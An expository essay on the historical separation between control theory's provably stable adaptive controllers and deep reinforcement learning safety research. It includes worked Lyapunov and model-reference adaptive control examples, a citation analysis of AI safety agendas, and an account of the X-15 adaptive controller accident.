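# Why control theory's provably safe learning and deep reinforcement learning safety stayed separate

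## What the two traditions share: states, policies, value functions and Lyapunov functions

Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that studies how to steer a system by measuring its behavior and acting on the measurements. Autopilots, cruise control and the regulators in chemical plants are applications of it. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a computer program improves its decisions by trial and error, using a numerical score as a guide. Its best-known early success was at the board game Go, and researchers now also use it on robots.

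Both fields study how to choose among the available inputs to a partly understood system so that it behaves well over time. Since the 1960s, control engineers have built controllers that learn while they run, and have proved that these controllers keep the system stable. Most machine-learning researchers who took up the safety of reinforcement learning after about 2015 did not start from this work. Both groups use the concepts below, but they have different names for most of them.

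### One problem in two notations

The *state* is a set of numbers that describes a system at a given moment fully enough that knowing more about its past would not help predict its future. For a swinging pendulum, these numbers are its angle and velocity. Engineers call the system being controlled the *plant*, whether it is a refinery, an aircraft or a simulation. A rule that turns the observed state into an action is called a *policy* in machine learning and a *controller* in engineering.

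Engineers also assign a cost to each combination of state and action, typically a penalty for being far from the target plus a penalty for effort. The *cost-to-go* of a state is the total future cost expected when starting there and following a given policy. Machine-learning researchers usually count in rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed, and call the expected total the *value function*. A policy that maximises the value function therefore also minimises the engineers' cost-to-go.

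| Idea | Reinforcement learning | Control theory |
|---|---|---|
| State | s | x |
| Action | a | u, the control input |
| What the actions affect | environment | plant |
| How the state changes | a probability distribution over next states, given s and a | a function f(x, u), plus a disturbance |
| Decision rule | policy, π | controller or feedback law, u = κ(x) |
| Score per step | reward, to maximise | cost, to minimise |
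| Long-run score from a state | value function, V | cost-to-go, J |

Some of the difference in vocabulary is deliberate. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto explain in a footnote to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard reinforcement learning textbook, that they use agent, environment and action instead of the engineers' controller, plant and control signal because those words mean something to more people. Other differences can cause confusion. In machine learning, V stands for the value function, but in control theory it usually stands for a Lyapunov function, a different object that the next paragraphs define. Tutorials still include conversion tables, such as those in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) and the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026).

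### Stability and Lyapunov functions

A controlled system is *stable* around a target state if the state stays near the target after a small disturbance. If the state also returns to the target in the long run, the system is *asymptotically stable*. Checking stability directly would mean following every possible trajectory forever.

The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way round that in the nineteenth century. Picture a marble in a bowl with some friction. Nobody needs to compute the marble's path to know that it will settle at the bottom, because its energy keeps falling and the bottom is where the energy is lowest. A *Lyapunov function* generalises the energy. It assigns a number U(s) to each state and meets three conditions:

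- U is zero at the target.
- U is positive everywhere else.
- U never rises from one step to the next while the policy is running.

If U strictly decreases everywhere away from the target, then under mild technical conditions the state converges to the target. The third condition is useful because it concerns only a single step, so we can establish how the system behaves over an infinite future by checking one inequality at every state.

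Finding U is the difficult part. There is no general method, and Vernade and colleagues say that constructing one takes hard work, skill and experience. By their account, much of the adaptive control literature of the past three decades, thousands of papers, has been as much about constructing Lyapunov functions as about designing controllers.

### A worked example

In one important family of problems the Lyapunov function comes free. Take a plant with a single number as its state and this rule of motion:

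next state = 1.2s + a

The target state is zero. Without control (a = 0), the state grows by a fifth at every step, so a small error becomes a large one. The cost of each step is s² + 10a², which weights squared effort ten times as heavily as squared error, and future costs are not discounted. This is a small example of the *linear quadratic regulator*, the standard teaching problem of optimal control. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) calls problems of this type the simplest non-trivial class in the subject and gives the general matrix formulas, but with one state variable, school algebra is enough.

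Suppose that the lowest achievable cost-to-go has the form J(s) = ps² for some positive number p. The best action now must minimise the cost of this step plus the cost-to-go of wherever the state lands:

ps² = minimum over a of [ s² + 10a² + p(1.2s + a)² ]

This is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, and solving problems with it is called *dynamic programming*. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = −1.2p/(10 + p) × s. Substituting this action into the equation gives p² − 5.4p − 10 = 0, whose only positive solution is p ≈ 6.86. The best policy is therefore a ≈ −0.488s. With this policy, the next state is 1.2s − 0.488s, or about 0.712s, so the error shrinks by more than a quarter at each step.

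At state s, the cost-to-go is about 6.86s². One step later the state is 0.712s, so the cost-to-go is 6.86 × 0.712² × s², or about 3.47s². The drop is about 3.38s², which matches the cost of the step, s² + 10 × (0.488s)². Starting from s = 10, the cost-to-go runs 685.8, 347.5, 176.1 and so on, and the costs of the first two steps are the differences between these values, 338.3 and 171.4.

The match follows from the definition of the cost-to-go. It is the cost of this step plus the cost-to-go from the next state, so it falls at each step by that step's cost. Here it is also zero at the target and positive elsewhere, so it meets all three of Lyapunov's conditions. The value function that a machine-learning researcher would compute to find the best policy is therefore also the certificate that an engineer would want before trusting that policy. Vernade and colleagues call this "a remarkable alignment".

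For the value function to serve as a Lyapunov function, the cost must penalise every departure from the target, and future costs must count in full. If future costs are discounted, as is usual in reinforcement learning, the optimal controller may fail to stabilise the plant. *Discounted LQR* (2025) sets out to fix this problem.

### Optimal, stable and safe

The alignment makes it easy to confuse three separate goals. *Optimality* means that no other policy has a lower expected total cost. Stability, as above, concerns staying near a target or returning to it. *Safety*, as control theorists use the word, means that the state never enters a specified forbidden region.

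*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea of safety to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who introduced it in 1977 for reasoning about whether programs are correct. Safety requires that bad things do not happen, while its counterpart, liveness, requires that good things eventually do. Convergence to a target is a liveness property. Formally, a system is safe with respect to a set of acceptable states if the set is *forward invariant*, meaning that every trajectory that starts inside it stays inside it.

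The same small plant can illustrate how the three goals differ. Suppose all negative states are forbidden and the state starts out positive.

| Policy | State after one step | Total cost from s | Stable? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = −0.488s | 0.712s | 6.86s² (the lowest) | yes | yes |
| a = −1.2s | 0 | 15.4s² | yes | yes |
| a = −2s | −0.8s | about 114s² | yes | no |
| a = 0 | 1.2s | infinite | no | yes |

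The policy a = −2s overshoots the target. From 10, the state jumps to −8, then 6.4, then −5.12, getting closer to the target but passing through the wall on the way. With no action, the state never touches the wall but grows without bound. Any policy of the form a = −ks with k between 0.2 and 2.2 brings the state to zero, but only one of them is optimal.

Whether a policy is optimal depends entirely on the cost function. Without the s² term, the cost function penalizes only effort, so the optimal policy is to do nothing, which leaves the system unstable. Even with a sensible cost function, an optimal controller can fail if the model of the plant is slightly wrong. Vernade and colleagues say that control engineers have historically ranked optimality below stability. They cite John Doyle's 1978 paper *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*, whose full abstract, "There are none," means that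 a standard kind of optimal controller has no guaranteed tolerance for modelling error.

A Lyapunov function can sometimes prove safety too. Since 6.86s² never rises under the best policy, a state that starts between −10 and 10 stays there. But every region that this function can certify is an interval centred on zero, so it includes negative states, which are behind the wall. Proving that the state never turns negative takes a different function, here h(s) = s. This function is non-negative on the permitted side and stays non-negative because the next state is 0.712s. Engineers call such a function a *barrier function*. Ames and colleagues argue that control theory gave safety much less attention than stability for most of its history, so the meaning of "safety" was not settled even among engineers.

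### Four groups of researchers

*Adaptive control* deals with plants whose equations have a known form but unknown numbers. In the example, an engineer might know that the next state is some multiple of s plus the action, without knowing that the multiple is 1.2. An adaptive controller adjusts its settings during operation to compensate for the unknown numbers. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the motivation to the autopilots of the 1950s, when high-performance aircraft flew in too wide a range of conditions for fixed settings to work. An early adjustment rule moved each setting in whatever direction reduced the error. This rule could make the system unstable, and from the mid-1960s researchers began to derive their rules from Lyapunov functions instead.

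*Reinforcement learning* became a field in the late 1980s. Its researchers usually assume much less about the plant than control theorists do and let the program find a good policy from the rewards it collects, most often in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1992), in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, explained it to engineers by dividing control problems into two kinds. In regulation and tracking problems, the system has to follow a reference path, and adaptive methods for these were already well known. In optimal control problems, the system has to maximise or minimise some measure of its behaviour, and they placed reinforcement learning in this second group. *Deep* reinforcement learning uses many-layered neural networks to represent the policy, the value function or a model of the plant. Recht sees nothing conceptually new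 in this but warns that proofs of convergence may no longer hold.

*Adaptive dynamic programming* is the control community's form of reinforcement learning. Its researchers approximate the optimal cost-to-go from data and look for a proof of stability. In the example, the approximation would mean learning 6.86 without being told the 1.2. Annaswamy and Fradkov list "approximate dynamic programming" and "neuro dynamic programming" as other names for the approach. *Adaptive Dynamic Programming* (2002) justifies the need for a proof in its abstract by saying that many applications of learning methods need a good approximation only most of the time, but a control system "must be stable all of the time".

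*Deep RL safety* is machine-learning research on keeping reinforcement learning agents with deep neural networks from causing harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), written by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, set out an early agenda. It dealt with accidents, meaning "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design", in machine learning generally. Two of its five problems arise when the objective is wrong. A formula like s² + 10a² may leave out something people care about (avoiding side effects), or an agent may score well on it in a way nobody intended (avoiding reward hacking). A third arises when the right objective is impractical to evaluate often. The remaining two are distributional shift, where conditions differ from those in training, and *safe exploration*, which means learning by trial without taking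 catastrophic actions. An adaptive control engineer would recognise safe exploration most readily of the five.

The two fields also use similar learning rules. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues, 2019) compares them. In both fields, the basic step is to change each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the current error. Control engineers found that outside disturbances could disrupt this rule, so they added a term that pulls the parameters back towards zero. Machine-learning researchers add the same term, which they call regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise in its data. The fields shared dynamic programming, the value function, much the same learning rule and, in the simplest case, the same proof of stability. Yet Gaudio and colleagues describe them as having "evolved in parallel", and in 2018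 Recht called the reinforcement learning and control communities "practically disjoint".

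## How little the two fields have drawn on each other

Recht's phrase "practically disjoint" was an informed impression, and the evidence for it is mixed. Reinforcement learning took its central equation from optimal control, and three of its leading researchers presented it to control engineers as a form of adaptive control. But two widely read safety agendas that AI researchers wrote in 2015 and 2016 together contain only one sentence about adaptive control and none about adaptive dynamic programming (ADP).

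### Contacts from the 1960s to the 2000s

Control engineers were using the phrase "reinforcement learning" in print by the mid-1960s, for controllers that improved by trial and error. One of reinforcement learning's standard test problems, balancing a pole on a moving cart, also has a history in engineering. In 1964 Widrow and Smith trained a controller on this task by showing it what a competent teacher would do. Michie and Chambers's 1968 program had no teacher and learned only from a signal that the pole had fallen or the cart had run out of track. Barto, Sutton and Anderson used the same task in 1983.

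Modern reinforcement learning also owes much to the psychology of animal learning. In the late 1970s the US Air Force paid for a project at the University of Massachusetts to assess the physiologist Harry Klopf's idea that individual neurons seek pleasure and avoid pain. Barto joined the project, and Sutton followed. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Barto recalled that Klopf rejected homeostasis, the then dominant idea that living systems work by "keeping things the same". Klopf was objecting to a view of biology, but homeostasis is very close to what engineers call regulation, the task for which they had built most of their adaptive controllers.

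Sutton and Barto write that they cannot be sure why optimal control and learning took so long to be combined. They think the main cause was probably that the disciplines were separate and had different goals. They also point to the common view of dynamic programming as a calculation to complete in advance from an accurate model. In its simplest form, it runs backwards in time, whereas a learner has to move forwards. One exception was Paul Werbos, who proposed learning methods that combined the two in 1977 and argued ten years later for closer ties between the subjects. Sutton and Barto date their full integration to 1989, when Chris Watkins published Q-learning.

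That explanation covers only optimal control. Sutton and colleagues then tried to extend the connection to adaptive control, in a talk at the American Control Conference in Boston in June 1991 and a paper published in the magazine *IEEE Control Systems* the following April. They distinguished indirect methods, which estimate a model of the plant and then compute a controller from it, from direct methods, which adjust the controller without forming a model. Nearly all the existing adaptive methods for optimal control were indirect and had to recompute the best actions from the latest model at every step, which took a great deal of computation. Q-learning was a direct alternative that needed little computation.

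Q-learning keeps an estimate, for every pair of state and action, of the total score from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. Take again the plant whose next state is 1.2s + a, with a cost of s² + 10a² at each step. Suppose the state is 10 and the program tries a = −5. It observes a cost of 350 and a next state of 7. It then adds its current estimate of the lowest cost achievable from 7, and moves its stored value for "action −5 in state 10" part of the way towards the sum. If its estimate for state 7 is already correct, at 336.0, the sum is 686.0, just above the 685.8 that the best action achieves. The program never uses or estimates the 1.2. (The 1992 version discounts future rewards, which the example leaves out.)

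Watkins had proved that for a finite number of states and actions the estimates converge to the true values, provided that the program keeps trying every action in every state. Sutton and colleagues called this a weak condition because any method that could solve the problem would have to meet it, but it is a severe one for an engineer with a real plant. If negative states are forbidden, a program in state 10 must still try a = −20 from time to time, which sends the state to −8. A stability proof is meant to give assurance about how the plant behaves in the meantime, and the convergence theorem gives none.

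Although the paper was meant to join the two fields, it treated stability as mainly a concern for other kinds of control problem. Sutton and colleagues called stability the key issue in regulation and tracking, and constrained optimisation the key issue in the problems reinforcement learning addresses. They named self-tuning regulators and model-reference methods, the mainstays of adaptive control, but did not discuss how to prove that a learning controller is stable. They drew mostly on a smaller branch of adaptive control that deals with Markov chains, which are systems that move at random from state to state. At least four of their references have adaptive control or adaptive controllers in the title, and three of the four are about Markov chains. They also reported that Q-learning's closest relative was a method that Jalali and Ferguson had presented at a control conference in 1989, and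 that the two lines of work had developed independently.

The two fields were in closest contact in the years that followed, among people who approximated the cost-to-go. Bertsekas's overview *Neuro-Dynamic Programming* uses that name and "reinforcement learning" for the same methods. He and John Tsitsiklis had coined the term "neuro-dynamic programming" for the combination of dynamic programming with neural networks, and published a book on it in 1996. The overview also links the subject to model predictive control, which is common in chemical plants and in which the controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out only the first step of each plan.

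Machine-learning researchers knew the engineers' side of this work. At the 1992 NIPS conference, Bradtke placed Werbos's method in the same family as those of Sutton and Watkins. He added that the few convergence proofs applied only to systems with finitely many states, which excludes most physical plants because positions and speeds vary continuously. A handbook on learning and approximate dynamic programming (ADP) followed in 2004, and later a series of joint symposia on ADP and reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, Barto and Dietterich describe ADP as a combination of several research traditions, including artificial intelligence.

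By 2015, machine-learning researchers could draw on more than twenty years of joint work with control theorists on value functions. They had much less to draw on for the control theorists' other achievement, the Lyapunov proofs that a controller stays stable while it learns.

### What the safety agendas cited

In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out the research they thought would keep AI useful and under control. *AI Magazine* had already published the article in 2015, after a conference on the future of AI, and an open letter supporting its priorities drew more than 8,000 signatures. The article mentions adaptive control in its passage on verification, which means proving that a system has certain formal properties.

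Russell and colleagues begin with ordinary software, whose correctness programmers can define relative to a known machine. A robot's designers know its surroundings only partly, which is a reason to let it learn, but learning makes verification harder still. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees mostly for unrealistically simple settings, and even there it needs impractically large samples. They then write that adaptive control theory, along with two neighbouring subjects, "is highly relevant but also faces the same difficulties". For adaptive control they cite only the textbook by Åström and Wittenmark.

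The remark is partly right, because an adaptive control theorem does rest on assumptions about the plant and does not hold if they are false. But engineers devised adaptive control to deal with plants they only partly know. The complaint about sample sizes doesn't easily apply to adaptive control either. Vernade and colleagues point out that many adaptive controllers have tracking guarantees even when the data are too poor to identify the plant's unknown parameters. The controller has to learn only as much as the task requires. Russell and colleagues did not discuss any of this, and a reader could easily have taken their remark as a reason to ignore adaptive control.

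Their agenda mostly uses the word "control" in a different sense from control theory. Its section on control deals with whether people can correct or switch off an AI system after it has begun to operate.

The next year, Amodei and colleagues published their agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which lists 170 references. The table below assigns each reference to a field based on its title. The ADP count excludes general works on reinforcement learning, and borderline control theory works have a separate row.

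| Subject | References | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive control | 0 | |
| Adaptive dynamic programming | 0 | |
| Other control theory | 4 | one book on H-infinity control, two papers on reachability, one on regional verification |
| Borderline | 8 | three on formal verification of aircraft or road traffic control, three on decisions under an uncertain Markov model, one on detecting changes in signals, one on safe automatic tuning of robots |

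The four works of control theory make up a little over 2 per cent of the list, and including the borderline cases raises the share to 7 per cent. Neither Werbos nor Bertsekas appears. The closest work to adaptive control is Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig's paper on tuning robots, which describes a method that adjusts a robot's settings automatically while trying to respect a safety limit with high probability.

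The control theory that Amodei and colleagues mention deals with worst cases and forbidden regions. H-infinity control designs a controller to withstand the most damaging disturbance. Reachability analysis works out which states a system can get to, or can always avoid. Regional verification bounds the chance that a noisy system leaves a given region within a given time. Amodei and colleagues return to reachability several times because it can be used to guarantee that a known, cautious policy can still rescue the system. They mention H-infinity control and regional verification in only one sentence, where they write that letting an agent explore freely inside a safe region "seems related" to both.

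Unfamiliarity with control theory cannot fully explain the two zeros. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the six authors, had written the paper on regional verification with the roboticist Russ Tedrake in 2012. The six also cited the agenda by Russell and colleagues, which calls adaptive control highly relevant, and thanked Daniel Dewey, who co-wrote it, for discussions. Many of their examples are systems that control engineers work on, including robot helicopters, power grids and industrial control systems. They even propose balancing a pole on a cart as a first experiment on learning from sparse rewards.

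"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does explain why it sets one neighbouring literature aside. It calls the formal verification of the US aircraft collision avoidance system "impressive and successful", but adds that such work had focused little on modern machine learning, where formal verification is often not feasible. It does not say whether the same objection applies to stability proofs for adaptive controllers.

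Two agendas are a small sample, and an agenda is more selective than a survey. On safe exploration, the topic closest to adaptive control, Amodei and colleagues explicitly leave the literature review to two earlier surveys, which may cite control work that the agenda does not. The agendas also do not show whether adaptive control and ADP researchers were reading about AI safety.

### Maps of the wider literature

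Larger studies avoid the problem of small samples, but they were designed to answer other questions. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map of science built by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which groups papers into clusters by who cites whom. They searched the map for phrases connected with robustness, interpretability and reward learning (teaching a system its goals through interaction with people). They found 42 clusters in which at least 5 per cent of papers used one of the phrases and at least half were about AI. After reading titles and abstracts, they kept eight clusters containing 15,197 papers.

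None of the eight clusters focuses on control theory or safe reinforcement learning, although "safe exploration" was one of the search phrases. The three robustness clusters are mainly about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. One of those clusters has 4,406 papers. The cluster closest to an engineer's concerns is about testing and verifying machine-learning systems, and it has 781 papers.

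This absence is hard to interpret because the map excludes clusters unless half of their papers are about AI. Safe reinforcement learning may have been too small or too scattered to form a cluster. Or its papers may have been grouped with control engineering papers in a cluster that this rule removed, in which case the map would leave out evidence of contact between the fields. Toner and Acharya warn that relevant work probably lies in clusters they left out.

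They did find *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but in a ninth cluster of 1,268 papers and books on the future of AI, which they describe separately because it is not mainly technical. Although the agenda was written to turn speculative worries into engineering problems, its citations place it among speculative works. It is the cluster's second most cited work, behind Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and ahead of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

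A later review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), gives a different impression. On 1 November 2023, they searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for a stage in a system's life, such as design or operation. The search found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential ones added 117. After screening, 383 remained.

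They then used software to graph which terms occur together in titles and abstracts, and saw four clusters. The largest is about the human and social reasons for safety research, another covers supervised learning, and a third covers adversarial attacks. The fourth joins safe reinforcement learning with control. Its papers are about keeping agents within constraints in uncertain surroundings, and they deal with stability, convergence and optimality. Most test their methods in simulation, but Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also found considerable work on the safety of nonlinear systems that uses reinforcement learning for optimal control, which is a fair description of ADP. They conclude that this research "directly mirrors the principles of control theory and systems engineering".

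They measured shared vocabulary, though. The two fields have had many words and equations in common since the 1950s, and Jalali and Ferguson's near-miss with Q-learning shows that people can work on the same problem without knowing about each other. The search terms also limit what the graph can contain. An adaptive control paper that never mentions AI or machine learning would not turn up, however relevant its theorem. A paper that proves a learning controller stable without calling it safe, robust or aligned would also be missing, because "stable" was not a search term.

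None of these authors counted how often papers on adaptive control or ADP cite papers on deep RL safety, or the reverse. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tested a different divide, between AI safety and AI ethics, more directly. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on either subject. They found that 83.1 per cent of co-authorships stayed within safety or within ethics, far more than when they shuffled the labels at random. About 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two.

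They chose co-authorship over citations because they regard citations as a noisy sign of intellectual influence. The same method would suit control and reinforcement learning, but it would need different venues. All twelve of their conferences are about machine learning, language processing, or AI safety and ethics, so a control engineer who publishes only in control journals would be missing from the network.

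### Is the separation overstated?

Some researchers who know both fields think their separation is overstated. Vernade and colleagues, who include the adaptive control theorist Miroslav Krstic and several reinforcement learning specialists, write of "decades of mutual influence". They point out that researchers connected temporal-difference learning, the idea behind much of reinforcement learning, with adaptive control and dynamic programming soon after Sutton introduced it. They call approximate dynamic programming a "key bridge" and think the two fields are now merging again.

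The agendas partly support this view. Russell and colleagues list control theory among the fields that had exchanged ideas with AI to a large degree over the previous twenty years. They also thank Thomas Dietterich for comments, and he had written with Barto about the mixed origins of approximate dynamic programming. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites only a handful of works from control theory, but it does cite them. Steinhardt's paper with Tedrake, the Bellman equation and the repeated use of reachability are all evidence against the claim that machine-learning researchers ignored control as a whole.

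But Vernade and colleagues also write that "a significant gap persists" and that the two fields "developed independently". Their 2026 tutorial explains model-reference adaptive control from first principles for readers who may be experts in reinforcement learning. This is some evidence that those readers have not been using the method for decades, although any tutorial has to explain some basics.

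Reinforcement learning researchers have drawn on some parts of control theory more than others. They adopted dynamic programming early, and it became the foundation of their field. They also adopted a few methods for handling worst cases and forbidden regions. They took almost nothing from adaptive control with Lyapunov proofs, even though it is the closest of the three to the safety researchers' concerns.

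ADP's absence from the 170 references is odd, because the two fields met mainly through ADP in the 1990s. It may have been left out partly because it is close to reinforcement learning. A machine-learning author who needs a method for approximating value functions can cite the standard reinforcement learning textbook, as Amodei and colleagues do, and has no need to cite the engineers' version of the same algorithm, but this omits the stability proof that engineers attached to their version.

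## Adaptive control's case: a controller that learns in operation needs a proof first

Each time an adaptive controller changes its settings, it alters the behaviour it is learning from. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that this makes the controller and plant together a nonlinear system, even when the plant alone is linear, so engineers have to establish stability before anything else. Engineers came to this view after finding that their first well-known learning rule could destabilise an otherwise stable plant.

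### The MIT rule

In 1958 Whitaker and colleagues proposed an adjustment rule for autopilots. The designer first writes down a *reference model*, a set of equations whose response to commands is the response the aircraft ought to have. The tracking error e is the plant's output minus the model's. Their rule, which engineers now call the MIT rule, changes each controller setting θ at the rate

θ' = −γe × ∂e/∂θ

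The prime means a rate of change over time, γ sets the speed of adaptation, and ∂e/∂θ is the rate at which the error changes as θ increases. This rule is gradient descent on the squared error, the same basic step that trains neural networks.

The trouble is that ∂e/∂θ describes how the error responds to a new setting that then stays put, whereas the rule keeps moving the setting. Take a plant with some inertia, whose output y obeys y'' + y' + y = θr, where r is the pilot's command and the right value of θ is 1. Under a constant command the model's output settles at r, and the MIT rule becomes θ' = −γre. Combining the two equations gives

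e''' + e'' + e' + γr²e = 0

By a standard test, the solutions die away only if γr² is less than 1. With γ = 0.1, the system is stable at a command of 3 but oscillates with growing amplitude at a command of 4. The plant is stable at every fixed value of θ, so the instability comes entirely from the learning. Annaswamy and Fradkov say the danger is greatest when the lag between measuring the error and adjusting the setting is long enough.

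### The X-15 accident

Minneapolis-Honeywell's MH-96, another early adaptive controller without a stability proof, flew on one of the three X-15s, the rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force operated from 1959 to 1968. The controller compared the aircraft's rotation with that of a reference model and multiplied the difference by a gain. A higher gain makes the aircraft follow the model more closely, but too high a gain makes the loop oscillate. The MH-96 therefore raised its gain until the loop was close to instability, then cut it when a small oscillation grew past a preset size.

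NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) is largely favourable. The system flew 65 times from December 1961 and reached 354,200 feet. Its designers did not need accurate advance knowledge of the aerodynamics, and NASA considered it superior to the fixed-gain controllers in the other two X-15s on flights out of the atmosphere. But its gain was away from the target most of the time. During re-entry, slack in the mechanical linkage hid the oscillation that would have indicated excessive gain, so the gain could stay at its maximum after the aircraft had reached denser air. On two flights, the control surfaces could not keep up with the system's pitch commands, and the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

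The last flight, on 15 November 1967, killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the sequence in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, arcing in an experiment's motor disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The aircraft drifted off its heading, and at 10:34:01 Adams reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin 29 seconds later in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 went into a *limit cycle*, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

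Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical disturbance precipitated the accident and that loads from the oscillating surfaces destroyed the aircraft. They also blame an instrument that displayed different quantities in two modes, and ground controllers who did not abort the flight when malfunctions appeared. They think Adams forgot to disengage the adaptive system when he switched to manual control, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillations. NASA's 1971 account of the break-up differs slightly, in that the aircraft lost its damping with the controls saturated, and its own motions after the spin exceeded the structural limits. In both accounts the controller prevented a recovery but was not the first cause. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace flight accident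 to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later asked whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. They simulated the flight, representing the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one control surface. Their model of the MH-96 lost the aircraft, while a controller with a Lyapunov proof recovered. The simulation does not support their broader conclusion that such a controller would have made every X-15 flight safe. They chose the fault themselves, and it was of the kind their controller was built to handle. Their model also could not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin.

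Engineers had begun to turn towards proofs before the crash, which gave them a vivid example of a danger they were already working on. The first redesigns based on Lyapunov functions appeared between 1963 and 1966. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) attribute the field's change of direction to "sobering lessons of tradeoffs between stability and performance", a much wider experience than one accident.

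### Deriving the learning rule from the proof

The redesign reversed the order of work. Instead of writing down a plausible learning rule and then asking whether it was stable, engineers chose a Lyapunov function and solved for the rule that would make it fall. The result is *model-reference adaptive control* (MRAC). It takes only a few lines for a plant with one state, in continuous time:

x' = ax + u

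The designer does not know the number a. Its true value is 1, so without control the state grows exponentially. The reference model, x_m' = −2x_m + 2r, follows the command r smoothly. The controller is u = −kx + 2r, where k is adjustable.

If the designer knew a, they could calculate the ideal k. The controlled plant obeys x' = (a − k)x + 2r, which is identical to the model when a − k = −2, so the ideal k is a + 2, or 3. Engineers call the requirement that such an ideal setting exists the *matching condition*. A plant with one state and direct control always meets it, but a plant with two states may not. If x₁' = ax₁ + x₂ and x₂' = u, the unknown a is in the first equation and u is only in the second, so no choice of u can cancel the ax₁ term immediately.

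Subtracting the model from the plant shows how the tracking error e = x − x_m behaves:

e' = −2e − (k − 3)x

The designer then needs a function that measures everything that is wrong at a given moment, which includes the wrong setting as well as the tracking error:

V = e²/2 + (k − 3)²/(2Γ)

Here Γ is a positive number of the designer's choosing. The rate of change of V is

V' = −2e² − (k − 3)ex + (k − 3)k'/Γ

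The middle term could have either sign, and it contains the unknown 3. But the designer can choose k', and setting k' = Γex makes the last two terms cancel, leaving V' = −2e².

The controller can compute Γex from its measurements without the number 3, which appears only in the proof. The proof requires only that such a number exists. V never rises, so e and k stay bounded. V also starts at a finite value, cannot go below zero and falls at a rate of 2e², so the error must shrink to zero if the command is bounded. The MIT rule for this plant would multiply the error by a smoothed and delayed version of x, whereas the Lyapunov rule uses x itself and so avoids that lag.

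### Two things the proof does not promise

The theorem is easy to test. Set the command to zero and start with x = 1, k = 0 and the model at rest, so that e = x. The equations become x' = (1 − k)x and k' = Γx², and dividing one by the other gives an exact relation between state and setting:

x² = 1 + (2k − k²)/Γ

The state grows to a peak of √(1 + 1/Γ) when k reaches 1, then shrinks to zero as k approaches 1 + √(1 + Γ).

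| Γ | Peak of x | Time of peak | Final k (ideal: 3) | V at start | V at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.005 | 0.01 | 11.05 | 0.545 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.62 | 2.41 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10.05 | 2.98 | 2.005 | 450.5 | 250.5 |

In all three runs the state goes to zero, as the theorem requires, but k never settles at 3. Estimating the plant from the final value of k at Γ = 1 would give a = 0.41, when a is actually 1. The controller stopped learning because there was no error left to correct. Control can therefore succeed without finding the true parameters, which engineers regard as one of the method's strengths.

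The run with Γ = 0.01 is more worrying because the state rises to ten times its starting value even though V falls the whole time. At the start, the penalty for the wrong setting is 450 and makes up nearly all of V. By the peak, that penalty has dropped to 200, so the e²/2 term can climb from 0.5 to 50.5 while V still falls. The proof guarantees only that the peak stays below about 30. If states above 5 were forbidden, this controller would be stable but unsafe, as control theorists use those words.

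A larger Γ solves the problem in this idealised plant, but at Γ = 100 the setting overshoots to 11, nearly four times the ideal. High gains are also dangerous when a plant has parts that the designer's model omits.

### Persistent excitation

Engineers know exactly what the missing ingredient for learning is. A signal is *persistently exciting* if it never stops carrying information about the unknown parameters. In the example, this means that there is a window of time T and a positive number α for which

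∫ x² dt ≥ α over every window of length T

With a zero command, the state decays to zero, so the integral shrinks towards zero and the condition fails. With a constant command of 1, the state settles at 1, the integral stays near T, and k converges to 3. When there are several unknowns, x² becomes a matrix, and the signals must vary in enough independent ways to cover every direction in parameter space. A constant command can then determine only one parameter.

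This creates a conflict, because a controller that works well keeps the plant steady, and a steady plant gives little information. The Soviet engineer Aleksandr Feldbaum described the conflict in 1960 under the name *dual control*. A good control action has to probe the plant enough to learn about it while staying cautious enough to keep it stable. Annaswamy and Fradkov equate this with the trade-off that machine-learning researchers call exploration and exploitation.

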